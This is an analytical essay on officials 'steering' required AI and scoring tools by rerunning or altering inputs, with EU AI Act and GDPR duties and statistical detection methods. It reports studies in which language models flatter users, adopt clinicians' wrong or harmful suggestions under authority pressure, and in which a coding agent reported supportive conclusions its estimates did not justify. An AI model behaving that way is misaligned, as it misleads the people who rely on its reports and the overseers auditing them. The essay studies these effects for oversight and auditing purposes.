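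Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, reached a partly different result on the same immigration question. They used two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5. Giving the agents an anti-immigration belief changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. But an explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's reports that supported the hypothesis from 10 to 90 percent, although its estimates hardly changed.

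Claude Code did this mainly by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. The numbers in these reports were about as good as before, but the conclusions no longer followed from them. A reviewer could catch this by applying a rule fixed in advance. The bias that Miao and colleagues found would be harder to catch because it affected the estimates themselves. Their agents had to choose one of 100 results, which may explain why a stated belief was enough to sway them.

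The 10 percent rate of supportive reports is a rough estimate, because it came from 20 runs with a neutral prompt. If it is right, someone who kept rerunning that prompt would have a better than even chance of getting a supportive report within seven runs, and the log would contain no biased instruction.

Official decisions rely more on argument than on statistics, but the evidence on argument is thinner. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models in simulated legal consultations and found that they could accept a client's unverified account and build professional-looking legal support for it. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) looked at models that write out their reasoning before answering medical questions. When a wrong suggestion came with a claim of authority, the models could use that reasoning to justify the suggestion instead of testing it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model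 reached its answer for the reasons it gives, even when it writes those reasons before the answer.

### Sycophancy in medical advice

An overseer may get a preferred answer without asking for it because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

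Doctors often have a diagnosis in mind when they consult a model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how mentioning it affects the model's recommendations. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, first without and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They told the models to do their own analysis.

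The models still moved towards the clinician's list. They named at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 65.8 percent of runs before seeing the list and in 93.5 percent after seeing it. An expert's list raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. When the list did not include the correct diagnosis, that share fell by an average of 5.4 points. The fall was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

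These averages suggest that sharing a good opinion helps more than sharing a bad one hurts, although the models may have just copied the correct diagnosis from the expert's list. Even when the doctor is right, if she enters her diagnosis and then writes that the AI agreed, a reader will think she had an independent second opinion. The AI may partly have repeated her opinion, just as the nurse's drug label was bound to match the order because she had copied it from there.

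Lopez and colleagues call this effect "content steering". Their term is broader than steering in the sense used here, because it includes cases where the doctor doesn't intend the effect. A doctor is steering in our sense if she knows that the model tends to agree and states her diagnosis so that the file will show support for it, but not if she shares her honest view in the hope of a useful reply.

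The misleading lists also contained bad next steps, which clinicians had graded by potential harm. On average, the models repeated 32.1 percent of the steps in the most severe category, those that could lead to a patient's death. The researchers ran each case 20 times. When they combined the runs by a fixed rule instead of choosing among them, keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half, the figure fell to 5.3 percent.

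The user's profession can matter too. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then presented a wrong diagnosis attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the researchers ran a further test on GPT-5-mini that changed only the source. Accuracy was 64.9 percent when the source was clinicians and 71.8 percent when it was neighbours.

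A clinician's opinion often deserves more weight than a neighbour's, but the clinicians in this experiment supplied no new evidence, and the models already had all the facts of the case. Overseers are usually professionals, so their opinions may influence a model more than those of the people they make decisions about.

Newer and larger models are harder to sway. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared 20 model configurations under five levels of pressure, the strongest of which appealed to authority. Larger models resisted much better than small ones, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in. The test used only ten patient records, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a hospital.

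Sycophancy also does not always make decisions worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model was measurably sycophantic, yet people who used it made more similar choices on average, and more accurate ones where a correct answer existed. If the model had mainly reinforced what each person already thought, their choices should have moved apart. This is reassuring about people who want advice, but less so about an overseer who has already made a decision and wants the file to support it, because she can ignore an unwelcome answer or ask again.

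### Evidence from workplaces

No field study seems to have measured how often staff steer a language model that their employer requires them to use. In the medical experiments, researchers wrote the clinicians' opinions and chose which ones would be wrong. Those experiments can show how easily a clinician's opinion changes a model's answer, but not how many doctors would exploit this.

The best field evidence concerns staff who had to use AI and did not much care what it answered. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that built an AI assistant for looking up technical, customer and regulatory information. Only 14.8 percent of staff tried it in its first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to send it at least 200 queries a month, and those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2 percent of average monthly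 pay.

By the end of June 2025, three months after the order, 59.1 percent had used the assistant at least once. Many seem to have been trying to reach 200 queries a month rather than to get answers. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Queries surged in the last days of the month. About 31 percent of them repeated an earlier query word for word or had nothing to do with work.

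The company later lowered the target to 100, but its branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare branches under the two targets. The lower target cut average use by about 29 queries per employee per month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the drop. Useful queries hardly changed. Sales staff also sold about 7 percent more, although this figure came from only eight branches. Under the higher target, the company's count of queries had made the assistant look more useful than it was.

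Other employers set such targets too. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some require staff to use a certain number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

An employee who uses AI only to fill a quota creates a record of use without the benefit that the use was meant to bring, much as the nurses did when they scanned a copied wristband. This is not steering, because the employee is not trying to get a particular answer. An overseer with a quota for AI checks could also meet it by running the checks and never reading the results.

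It also makes steering harder to recognise in a log. An employee might send the same query five times to reach a target, to get a clearer answer or to get a different one. Gong and colleagues had good reason to suspect the first motive, because the repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became less frequent when the target was lowered. Timing would not give the same evidence about an overseer who reruns a model until its answer matches hers, because she has no such deadline.

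## What EU law requires of overseers and their records

In most of the cases so far, the deployer largely decided for itself what its records would contain. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 regulation, will limit that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides most of the duties between providers and deployers. The *provider* is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system "under its authority", according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. An official who runs a tool at work does so under her employer's authority, so the employer is the deployer, and the duties related to steering fall on organisations and not on her.

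### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The list of high-risk uses on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and tools that score people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that decisions about benefits can seriously affect a person's livelihood and rights.

Many of the tools described earlier would probably fall outside the Act even if they were used in the EU. The Act covers only software that "infers" how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It would therefore cover a language model or a score that software had learned from past cases, but probably not a points-based form like the housing office's. It is less clear whether it covers simple statistical scores.

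The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits and credit. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

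Systems already in use have longer to comply. A public authority whose tool was in service before December 2027 must comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the tool's design changes significantly. A private bank with an equally old tool has to comply only if the tool's design changes significantly.

The missing standards matter because the Act's rules on logs and oversight are general, and a provider that follows an official standard can presume that its system complies. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists only one of these standards as ready, and it covers quality management by providers.

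### Three runs on one application

Suppose a city in the EU uses a tool trained on past cases to score applications for a hardship payment. Applicants who score 60 or more get the money. Ms Costa tells an official that she looks after her disabled brother for about ten hours a week. The official enters ten and gets a score of 52. She changes the answer to 18 and gets 58, then to 21 and gets 61, and files the third result. The official has no reason to think Ms Costa provides 21 hours of care, but she believes the family needs the payment.

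*Article 12*, part of the European Commission's official online guide to the Act, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow" for the automatic recording of events. The logging system must be able to record events relevant to spotting situations in which the AI system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

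The article sets minimum contents only for the records of remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The table applies the rules to Ms Costa's case.

| What a reviewer would want | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| The time of each run | Explicit only for remote biometric identification |
| The two runs the official discarded | Not explicit; depends on whether they count as relevant events |
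| The answers 10, 18 and 21 | Not explicit; biometric systems must log the input that led to a match |
| The official's name | Explicit only for people who verify a biometric match |
| Her reason for changing the answer | No explicit requirement |
| Storage for at least six months | Required for automatic logs under the organisation's control |

There is a good argument that the system should log all three runs, because the city cannot properly monitor how the tool operates if it sees only the results officials chose to file. But a provider could reply that the final form and score are enough to monitor a benefits tool, and the article does not clearly rule that out.

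The provider has considerable influence over the answer. The city must monitor the tool using the provider's instructions, and the European Commission's *Article 13* requires those instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. If the provider designs a log that keeps only the last run, the city may not realise that earlier runs are missing.

Once a log exists, the duty to keep it is clearer. Providers must keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months (activeMind.legal's *Article 19*), and the European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both articles require the period to suit the system's purpose. A city that looked only at the minimum might delete the log of Ms Costa's payment after six months, which would be hard to defend if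 it reviews the payment after a year.

Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires. Under the Act, a bank like the one whose loan officers re-entered data would not be free to delete the database that held the discarded runs. But the Act would not clearly require the bank to create such a database or look at it.

### Whether the Act covers steering

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight rule, which gives Ms Costa's official an honest alternative. The provider must supply the tool in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse its output. The city must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Australian law bars assessors from changing a funding level. An EU deployer that copied this bar would struggle to argue that its assessors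 had the authority to oversee the tool, though it might argue that someone more senior had it.

The official could therefore have left the 52 in place and approved the payment openly. Article 14 does not require her to give a reason for an override or require the system to record one. National law often requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, which may fill part of that gap.

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of this bias. The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but the deployer controls much of their work setting.

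Steering raises the same difficulty, since a provider cannot reduce an official's caseload or remove a loan officer's bonus. It is also the opposite of over-reliance. The official in Ms Costa's case did not trust the 52 at all, so a warning against trusting the tool too much would give her no reason to stop steering it.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes closest to covering steering. Oversight must aim to reduce the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise from such misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse resulting from foreseeable human behaviour. Given the evidence from banks and child welfare agencies, a provider could hardly claim that staff changing answers to reach a cut-off was unforeseeable. But Article 14 treats the overseer as a safeguard against misuse and has no specific rule for an overseer who misuses the system. Only biometric identification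 needs a second check, by at least two people, and the law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

The rule on input data requires a deployer that controls the data to ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative". Ms Costa's hours of care are plainly relevant, but the rule does not cover whether the figure is true. The duty to keep personal data accurate comes from the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR. An official who knowingly files a false figure puts her employer in breach of the GDPR, and she may also be breaking national rules on public records.

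The Act covers steering indirectly, through the city's duties to use the tool according to its instructions, monitor it and appoint competent overseers. A city that ignored obvious signs of steering could be failing in those duties, but one that looked at properly kept logs and missed three quick runs on a single form might not be.

### When a score is the decision

Whether a person or a machine made a decision has legal consequences in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. This right has exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

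In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how this applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how her score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, saying this was a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

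The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation of her score, because SCHUFA could have refused to give one on the ground that it had made no decision, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

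Ms Costa's city both runs the tool and makes the decision, so that gap does not arise. But the Court looked at what actually determined the outcome, and the same approach would make it hard for the city to rely on an official's signature if officials almost always followed the score. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement likewise counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

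Steering makes that test much harder to apply, because a high rate of agreement can mean either that staff defer to a tool or that they have learned to control it. Suppose the city finds that the filed score and the final decision agree in 990 of 1,000 cases. If officials changed answers in 200 of those cases until the score suited them, people decided those 200 cases and used the tool to record the result, even though it looks as if the tool decided them.

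Both sides would struggle to argue such a case. If an official had lowered Ms Costa's hours to get a refusal, she might complain that a machine had decided her claim, because the file suggests it did. To prove that a person decided it, the city would have to show that its own official had falsified the form. A court might still call the decision automated, since secretly changing an answer is not the meaningful review the guidance describes. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle this, because nobody in that case had altered the data to get a particular score.

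The right to an explanation has the same weakness. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people badly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The city might tell Ms Costa in good faith that ten hours of care gave her a score below 60. She could spot the mistake if the explanation included the number of hours and she had told the official a different number. But people whose scores an official has pushed up are unlikely to ask for an explanation. If the city's budget is fixed, applicants who lost out as a result can ask only about their own decisions, in which every entry may be true.

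The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86. But the rules defining which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

### Who is responsible for a steered result

The official is responsible for the false answer because she typed a figure she did not believe when she could have disagreed openly. The AI Act adds no penalty for her personally, but her employer can discipline her, and national law may impose further penalties.

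The city remains responsible to applicants for its decisions, regardless of who typed the answers. It chose the tool, sets the officials' workload, and decides how to treat officials who override the tool. If it discouraged overrides or never checked the logs, it made steering more attractive and easier to hide.

The provider is responsible for the design. If it knew that users rerun applications near the cut-off and still supplied a log that kept only the last run, it deserves some blame for the missing evidence. But it cannot check how many hours Ms Costa spends with her brother, so blaming it for every false entry would make little sense.

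These shares change if the tool itself was wrong. Suppose the provider trained it on data that undercounted family carers, and Ms Costa deserved the payment with ten hours. The official's false answer got her the right outcome but hid the provider's mistake from everyone else. A similar carer whose official answered truthfully would still be refused.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a system fails, the nearest human can take the blame for something she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and they took much of the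 blame for an accident that the plant's design had helped to cause.

An overseer who steers does not fit this description, because she had control and used it. Until someone discovers the false answer, the tool may even be blamed instead of her. If Ms Costa's payment turns out to be unjustified, the file suggests that the tool made a mistake, and the provider may waste time looking for a fault in the tool.

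Elish's idea of a crumple zone becomes more useful after the discovery, because an overseer can deserve blame for a false entry and also be wrongly blamed for the conditions that led to it. Three runs in the log make her an obvious culprit, and the city could blame her for everything, including a badly trained tool or a rule against overrides. The European bank could similarly have blamed its loan officers for false entries without mentioning that it had tightened the cut-off and left their targets unchanged. Staff who had corrected honest mistakes would also be at risk, because their logs can look the same.

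### The argument over human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He writes that the evidence suggests people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting a tool's mistakes. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed tools seem acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility because a person is formally in charge.

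Steering fits the second criticism better than the first. An overseer who steers may be able to see that a score is wrong, but she conceals her disagreement, so the city can report that a trained official checked every case and almost never found fault with the tool. A bad tool therefore looks better the more successfully staff steer it. This gives stronger false reassurance than an overseer who fails to notice mistakes, because steering also removes the mistakes from the filed results.

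Oversight can work, so Green's first criticism goes too far if it means otherwise. Allegheny County's call screeners often made up for faulty scores, and they could disregard a score openly and look up the family's records themselves. Most EU overseers will have the formal power to disregard an output openly, but Article 14 cannot ensure that they have the time or information to look into the case themselves.

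Other arguments for oversight hold even if overseers miss some errors. *Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* identifies three reasons for keeping people involved: they can reduce mistakes and bias, they can be held to account where a machine cannot, and they can bring empathy and knowledge of individual circumstances to a decision. It finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

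Steering weakens the second reason most, because an official whose part in the decision is hidden is not accountable for it. Its effect on the third is more complicated. The official in Ms Costa's case may have steered because she understood the family's circumstances. Removing her would prevent the false entry, but it would also remove the person most likely to notice that a carer's needs do not fit the form. Allowing her to disagree openly would keep her knowledge in the process and let someone else test it.

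Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, makes a more modest criticism than Green's. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes him as saying, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." His criticism is a good reason not to rely on oversight alone, but not a reason to abolish it.

Green himself would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This would be slower, and a small city might struggle to produce the evidence. The city would also have to test its overseers as well as its software, and a test based only on filed results would count Ms Costa's official as having agreed with the tool.

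## How a deployer can detect steering

Detecting steering depends first on what the deployer stores. If the software has deleted the first two runs, nobody can spot what Ms Costa's official did.

Drug manufacturers have faced the same problem. Their laboratories test samples from each batch, and a chemist who dislikes a failing result can keep testing until they get a passing one. Newton's *Data Integrity* describes this practice, "testing into compliance", as reporting the desired value and ignoring the earlier ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2018 guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, prohibits it. Laboratories have to keep all their results, including failed ones, and record and investigate any aborted run. They can exclude a result only for a documented scientific reason, and the reviewer still sees it. Staff may not share log-ins to enter or change data,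 because then nobody could tell who did what.

A deployer could adapt these rules to a required system.

| What to store | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Every run, including abandoned ones, with its inputs and result | To see what the filed result replaced |
| Who changed each input, when and why | To check the explanation against other evidence |
| The version of the system and its cut-off | To recalculate the score under the rules in force that day |
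| For a language model, the full prompt, earlier conversation and settings | To see changes in wording that may have changed the answer |
| The overseer's own view, recorded before she sees the result | To see whether later changes moved the result towards it |

Suppose an official records her own view of 100 applicants before running the tool. The tool's first result matches her view in 80 cases, but the result she files matches it in 98. Honest corrections should sometimes move a result away from her view, so a reviewer has reason to look at the changes, although they may still be honest. If the tool is a language model, her view should stay out of the prompt, or the model may repeat it.

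A detailed log records how fast each official works and how often she changes her mind, and a manager could use it to rank staff by speed. It also preserves mistaken answers about applicants that the software would otherwise have deleted. Staff who fear that a second run looks suspicious may leave mistakes uncorrected. The deployer can reduce these risks by limiting who can read the log and how long it is kept, and by telling staff what it records and why. Secret logging might catch more people steering at first, but staff would have good reason to resent it once they found out.

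### Too many cases just past the cut-off

If nobody steers, the number of applicants should change smoothly from one score to the next. If officials lift people over a cut-off of 60, there will be too few applicants at 58 and 59 and too many at 60 and 61. Statisticians check for this with a density test. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes a simple version, which takes the cases in a narrow band around the cut-off and checks whether coin tosses could have produced the split between the two sides. Another version estimates how common scores are on each side and tests whether the two estimates meet at the cut-off.

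Suppose the housing office expects 200 applicants just above its cut-off, judging by the numbers at nearby scores, but finds 280. Chance would rarely move a count of 200 by more than about 30. The surplus of 80 is 29 percent of the cases observed. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) cites researchers who similarly used the size of a jump to estimate the share of manipulated cases near a cut-off.

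The test does not show which 80 cases are surplus. If the office picked one of the 280 files at random and accused the official who handled it, it would be wrong 71 percent of the time. The surplus is also only as reliable as the expected number. If the office should have expected 230 applicants rather than 200, the surplus would be 50, or 18 percent of the files.

*Regression discontinuity design in perinatal epidemiology and birth cohort research* (2022) warns that the test is informative only if officials push cases in one direction. If they moved 80 applicants above the line and 80 others below it, the office would find the usual number on each side. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) notes that two such groups would rarely cancel out exactly, but even partial cancellation would hide some of the steering.

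Bunching can also have innocent causes. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Retakes by pupils who fail add passing scores, so the researchers used only first attempts. In maths and science, they also adjusted for the charts that convert raw marks into final scores, which make some scores more common than others. They still estimated that between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short.

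Official rules contributed to this. Schools had to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored from 60 to 64, just below the main pass mark of 65. Even if every second marking was honest, rechecking only near misses could add passes but not remove any. Manipulation fell by about 80 percent in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-marking near misses. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking. A deployer that finds bunching should therefore check its own procedures before it suspects its staff.

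### Colombia's welfare score

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found bunching in records collected between 1994 and 2003, covering about 18 million people in Colombian towns and cities. Interviewers asked families about their homes, education, work and income, and a computer program used a fixed formula to turn the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers.

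From 1994 to 1997, the estimated jump in the scores at 47 was between 0.02 and 0.08 each year, too small to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.87 in 1998, 1.21 in 1999 and a peak of 1.68 in 2001, with too many families just inside the limit. Some time after July 1997, the government had explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet.

Before then, local politicians seem to have used the interviews themselves to win votes. Many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections, most noticeably before those in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Once people understood that they needed a low score, an interview alone was worth less to them, and officials now knew how to produce a low score.

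In the six months before an election, the jump was also larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been closer. A race closer by one standard deviation went with a jump larger by about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers found no such link earlier in the election year or in the same months a year before. This supports a political motive, although the main estimate used only 132 observations. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run again later.

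Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the stored answers and mostly got the same results, so in most places someone had probably changed the answers rather than typed a new score over the old one. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their answers on schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker had handled all the interviews.

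The researchers identified about 415,000 people across the country with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a national household survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997.

Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. The formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers do not cluster just below 47. A recession in 1999 could have made more families poor, but household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 showed no jump at the cut-off. Municipalities also did not seem to have moved on to poorer neighbourhoods over time, and doing so would have lowered scores generally without producing a sharp break at one number.

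The evidence of manipulation is therefore strong, but it is less clear how much the release of the formula contributed. Every municipality could learn the formula at about the same time, so the researchers could not compare places with and without it. Families were also learning that the score mattered, which gave politicians more reason to lower it. The bunching also does not show who changed the answers. Families could lie and interviewers could help them, but neither explains 45,000 matching scores in one day.

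Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed. They acknowledge that some of those people may have needed the help. In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and kept its formula secret, but a later study they cite found individuals manipulating the new system too.

### Changes after an unwelcome result

A deployer that has kept a record of every run can check whether inputs change mainly after an unwelcome result and how soon the next run follows. As at the European bank, neither pattern proves much on its own, because honest staff also recheck unwelcome results, and a quick rerun may only mean that someone corrected a typing error or that the screen froze.

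Sometimes the rules require another run. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) tells mortgage lenders to resubmit an application if the checked figures differ too much from the ones they entered. For example, a lender must resubmit if it finds that debt payments take up 40 percent of the borrower's income instead of 35, a correction that makes the borrower look worse. A reviewer could set such runs aside and focus on changes that improved the result without any new document or conversation to explain them.

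With a language model, there may be no changed input to find. But if the deployer has stored the prompt and can still use the same version of the model, it can rerun the prompt 50 times and count how often the filed answer appears. One rare answer is not suspicious, because an honest official will sometimes get one on her first try. But suppose the model recommends priority in one run in five for a group of applicants, and an official has filed that recommendation for two thirds of them. She would get about that share by running the model up to five times per case and stopping when it recommended priority. This check would miss an official who had reworded the prompt until it reliably gave her answer.

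### Contradictory notes and unusual overseers

A reviewer can compare an overseer's structured answers with her notes. The two can conflict for innocent reasons, as in Washington state, so contradictions are the strongest evidence of steering when they cluster near the cut-off. If 10 percent of all files contain a contradiction but 30 percent of files just past the cut-off do, poor note-taking is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The comparison is much weaker if the overseer has a language model write her notes from the completed form.

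Reviewers can also look for overseers whose results differ from their colleagues', but the difference may come from their caseloads. In New York, teachers inflated the scores of Black and Hispanic pupils more often than those of other pupils. Dee and colleagues found that the gap largely disappeared among pupils who scored near a cut-off, so it arose mainly because Black and Hispanic pupils were more likely to score in that range. An official who interviews people at a night shelter may likewise have many more applicants near the housing tool's cut-off than a colleague at the main office. A fair comparison between officials uses cases with similar first scores, and enough of them to rule out luck.

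This test also misses steering that everyone does. Excluding the top and bottom tenth of schools, New York schools inflated between 24 and almost 60 percent of their near-miss scores. A school at the lower end of that range would have compared well with other schools while still inflating about a quarter of those scores.

### A second assessment and later outcomes

The deployer can ask someone else to reassess the same people without seeing the first answers or the score. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a version of this in Chicago, where Jacob and Levitt had developed a method for detecting teachers who changed pupils' test answers. The method looked for unusually large gains in test scores and for suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

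In spring 2002 the school district used the method to choose classes for a second test three to four weeks after the first. Specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version of the test and guarded the answer sheets. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, they retested 117 classes, 76 of them under suspicion. The rest were for comparison. Some of these had made large gains with normal-looking answers, and the researchers had picked others at random.

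On the retest, scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the comparison classes kept almost all their gains, so the drop was not simply due to a harder test. The researchers had chosen the suspected classes before the retest, which makes the result strong evidence that their method worked.

A deployer needs a comparison group for the same reason. Two honest assessors can disagree about whether someone is "in urgent need", and a person's situation may change between interviews. If the second assessor disagrees with 15 percent of randomly chosen assessments and 40 percent of the flagged ones, the extra 25 points need an explanation. The random sample can also reveal steering that the other tests missed. But reassessment is expensive. Chicago could afford to retest at most 120 classes, although Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in about 200 each year.

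Later outcomes can provide another check, as loan defaults did at the European bank, but they may take years to appear. They can also mislead when the benefit itself changes the outcome. Dee and colleagues estimated that having an exam score inflated made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma, apparently because some pupils had moved on without learning the basics. A reviewer who looked only at graduation might conclude that the teachers had been right about these pupils. Similarly, an applicant who gets a flat because of a false answer may do well because having the flat helps her.

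### When the facts are true or the rules have changed

Several of these tests fail when an overseer changes the facts instead of the entries, for example when a transplant team chooses a treatment to raise a patient's rank. The entries then match the notes and documents, a second assessor finds the same facts, and the system may have been run only once. Cases can still bunch at a numerical threshold if people arrange the facts to meet it. Otherwise the deployer has to compare these cases with similar ones from places where staff have nothing to gain, or look at later outcomes.

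A changed rule is even harder to detect from individual files. If a manager lowers the housing tool's cut-off from 60 to 55, tests for bunching, repeat runs, contradictory notes and unusual overseers will not reveal the change, and a second assessor who uses the new rule will agree with the result.

The deployer needs a separate record of who changed the rules, when and why. The FDA recommends that the people who can alter a laboratory system's files and settings be independent of those responsible for its results. The deployer can also run a sample of old cases under both the old and new rules. If 60 of 1,000 applicants move from refusal to approval, a reviewer can see who gained. She will still have to ask why the manager made the change, because lowering a cut-off can be a legitimate policy.

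### What a flag justifies

A test for steering can be fairly accurate and still flag mostly overseers who don't steer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 overseers steer, and a test catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The test would flag 40 overseers who steer and about 48 who don't.

| | Steer | Do not steer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | about 48 | about 88 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 902 | about 912 |
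| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 88 flagged overseers, or about 45 percent, steered. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 19 honest overseers for every one who steers. The test also misses 10 overseers who steer.

Nobody knows how many overseers steer the systems they are required to use, but 5 percent is plausible. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary school classes each year. If steering is more common, a flagged overseer is more likely to have steered. If 200 of the 1,000 overseers steered, the same test would flag 200 people, 160 of them correctly.

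A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the deployer applied an equally accurate and independent test to the 88 flagged overseers, the test would flag about 34 of them again, and 32 of those would have steered. But the same innocent circumstance can often trigger more than one of the tests in use. The official at the night shelter may have unusually many cases just past the cut-off and unusually many repeat runs because so many of her applicants are near the cut-off.

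Fannie Mae's *Mortgage Fraud Prevention* cautions that one or more warning signs in a file do not necessarily mean anyone intended fraud. A flag justifies reading the full log, checking documents, asking the overseer to explain and having someone else reassess a sample of her cases, but not punishing her or taking a benefit away from an applicant. In Chicago, the district responded to suspicious answers with retests and used the results to open investigations into 29 classes.

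## How a deployer should respond

Suppose the city investigates the three runs on Ms Costa's application, and the official admits that she never believed the 21 hours. In most cases, the city should leave disciplining the official until last. Until it knows whether the tool was treating carers unfairly, it cannot tell what the false entry did or who else has a similar problem. Colleagues who see her punished first will also be slower to talk about their own cases. But if someone is still falsifying entries or could delete the log, the deployer should suspend that person's access at once.

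### The order of steps

A deployer should first protect anyone affected. Ms Costa answered truthfully, so the city should keep paying her while it investigates. It should save the logs, which it might otherwise delete after six months, and look for applicants who lost money because of false entries. This step can be urgent in a hospital. If a nurse gave Mr Ahmed's tablet to the patient next door, that patient needs a doctor before anyone asks about the copied wristband.

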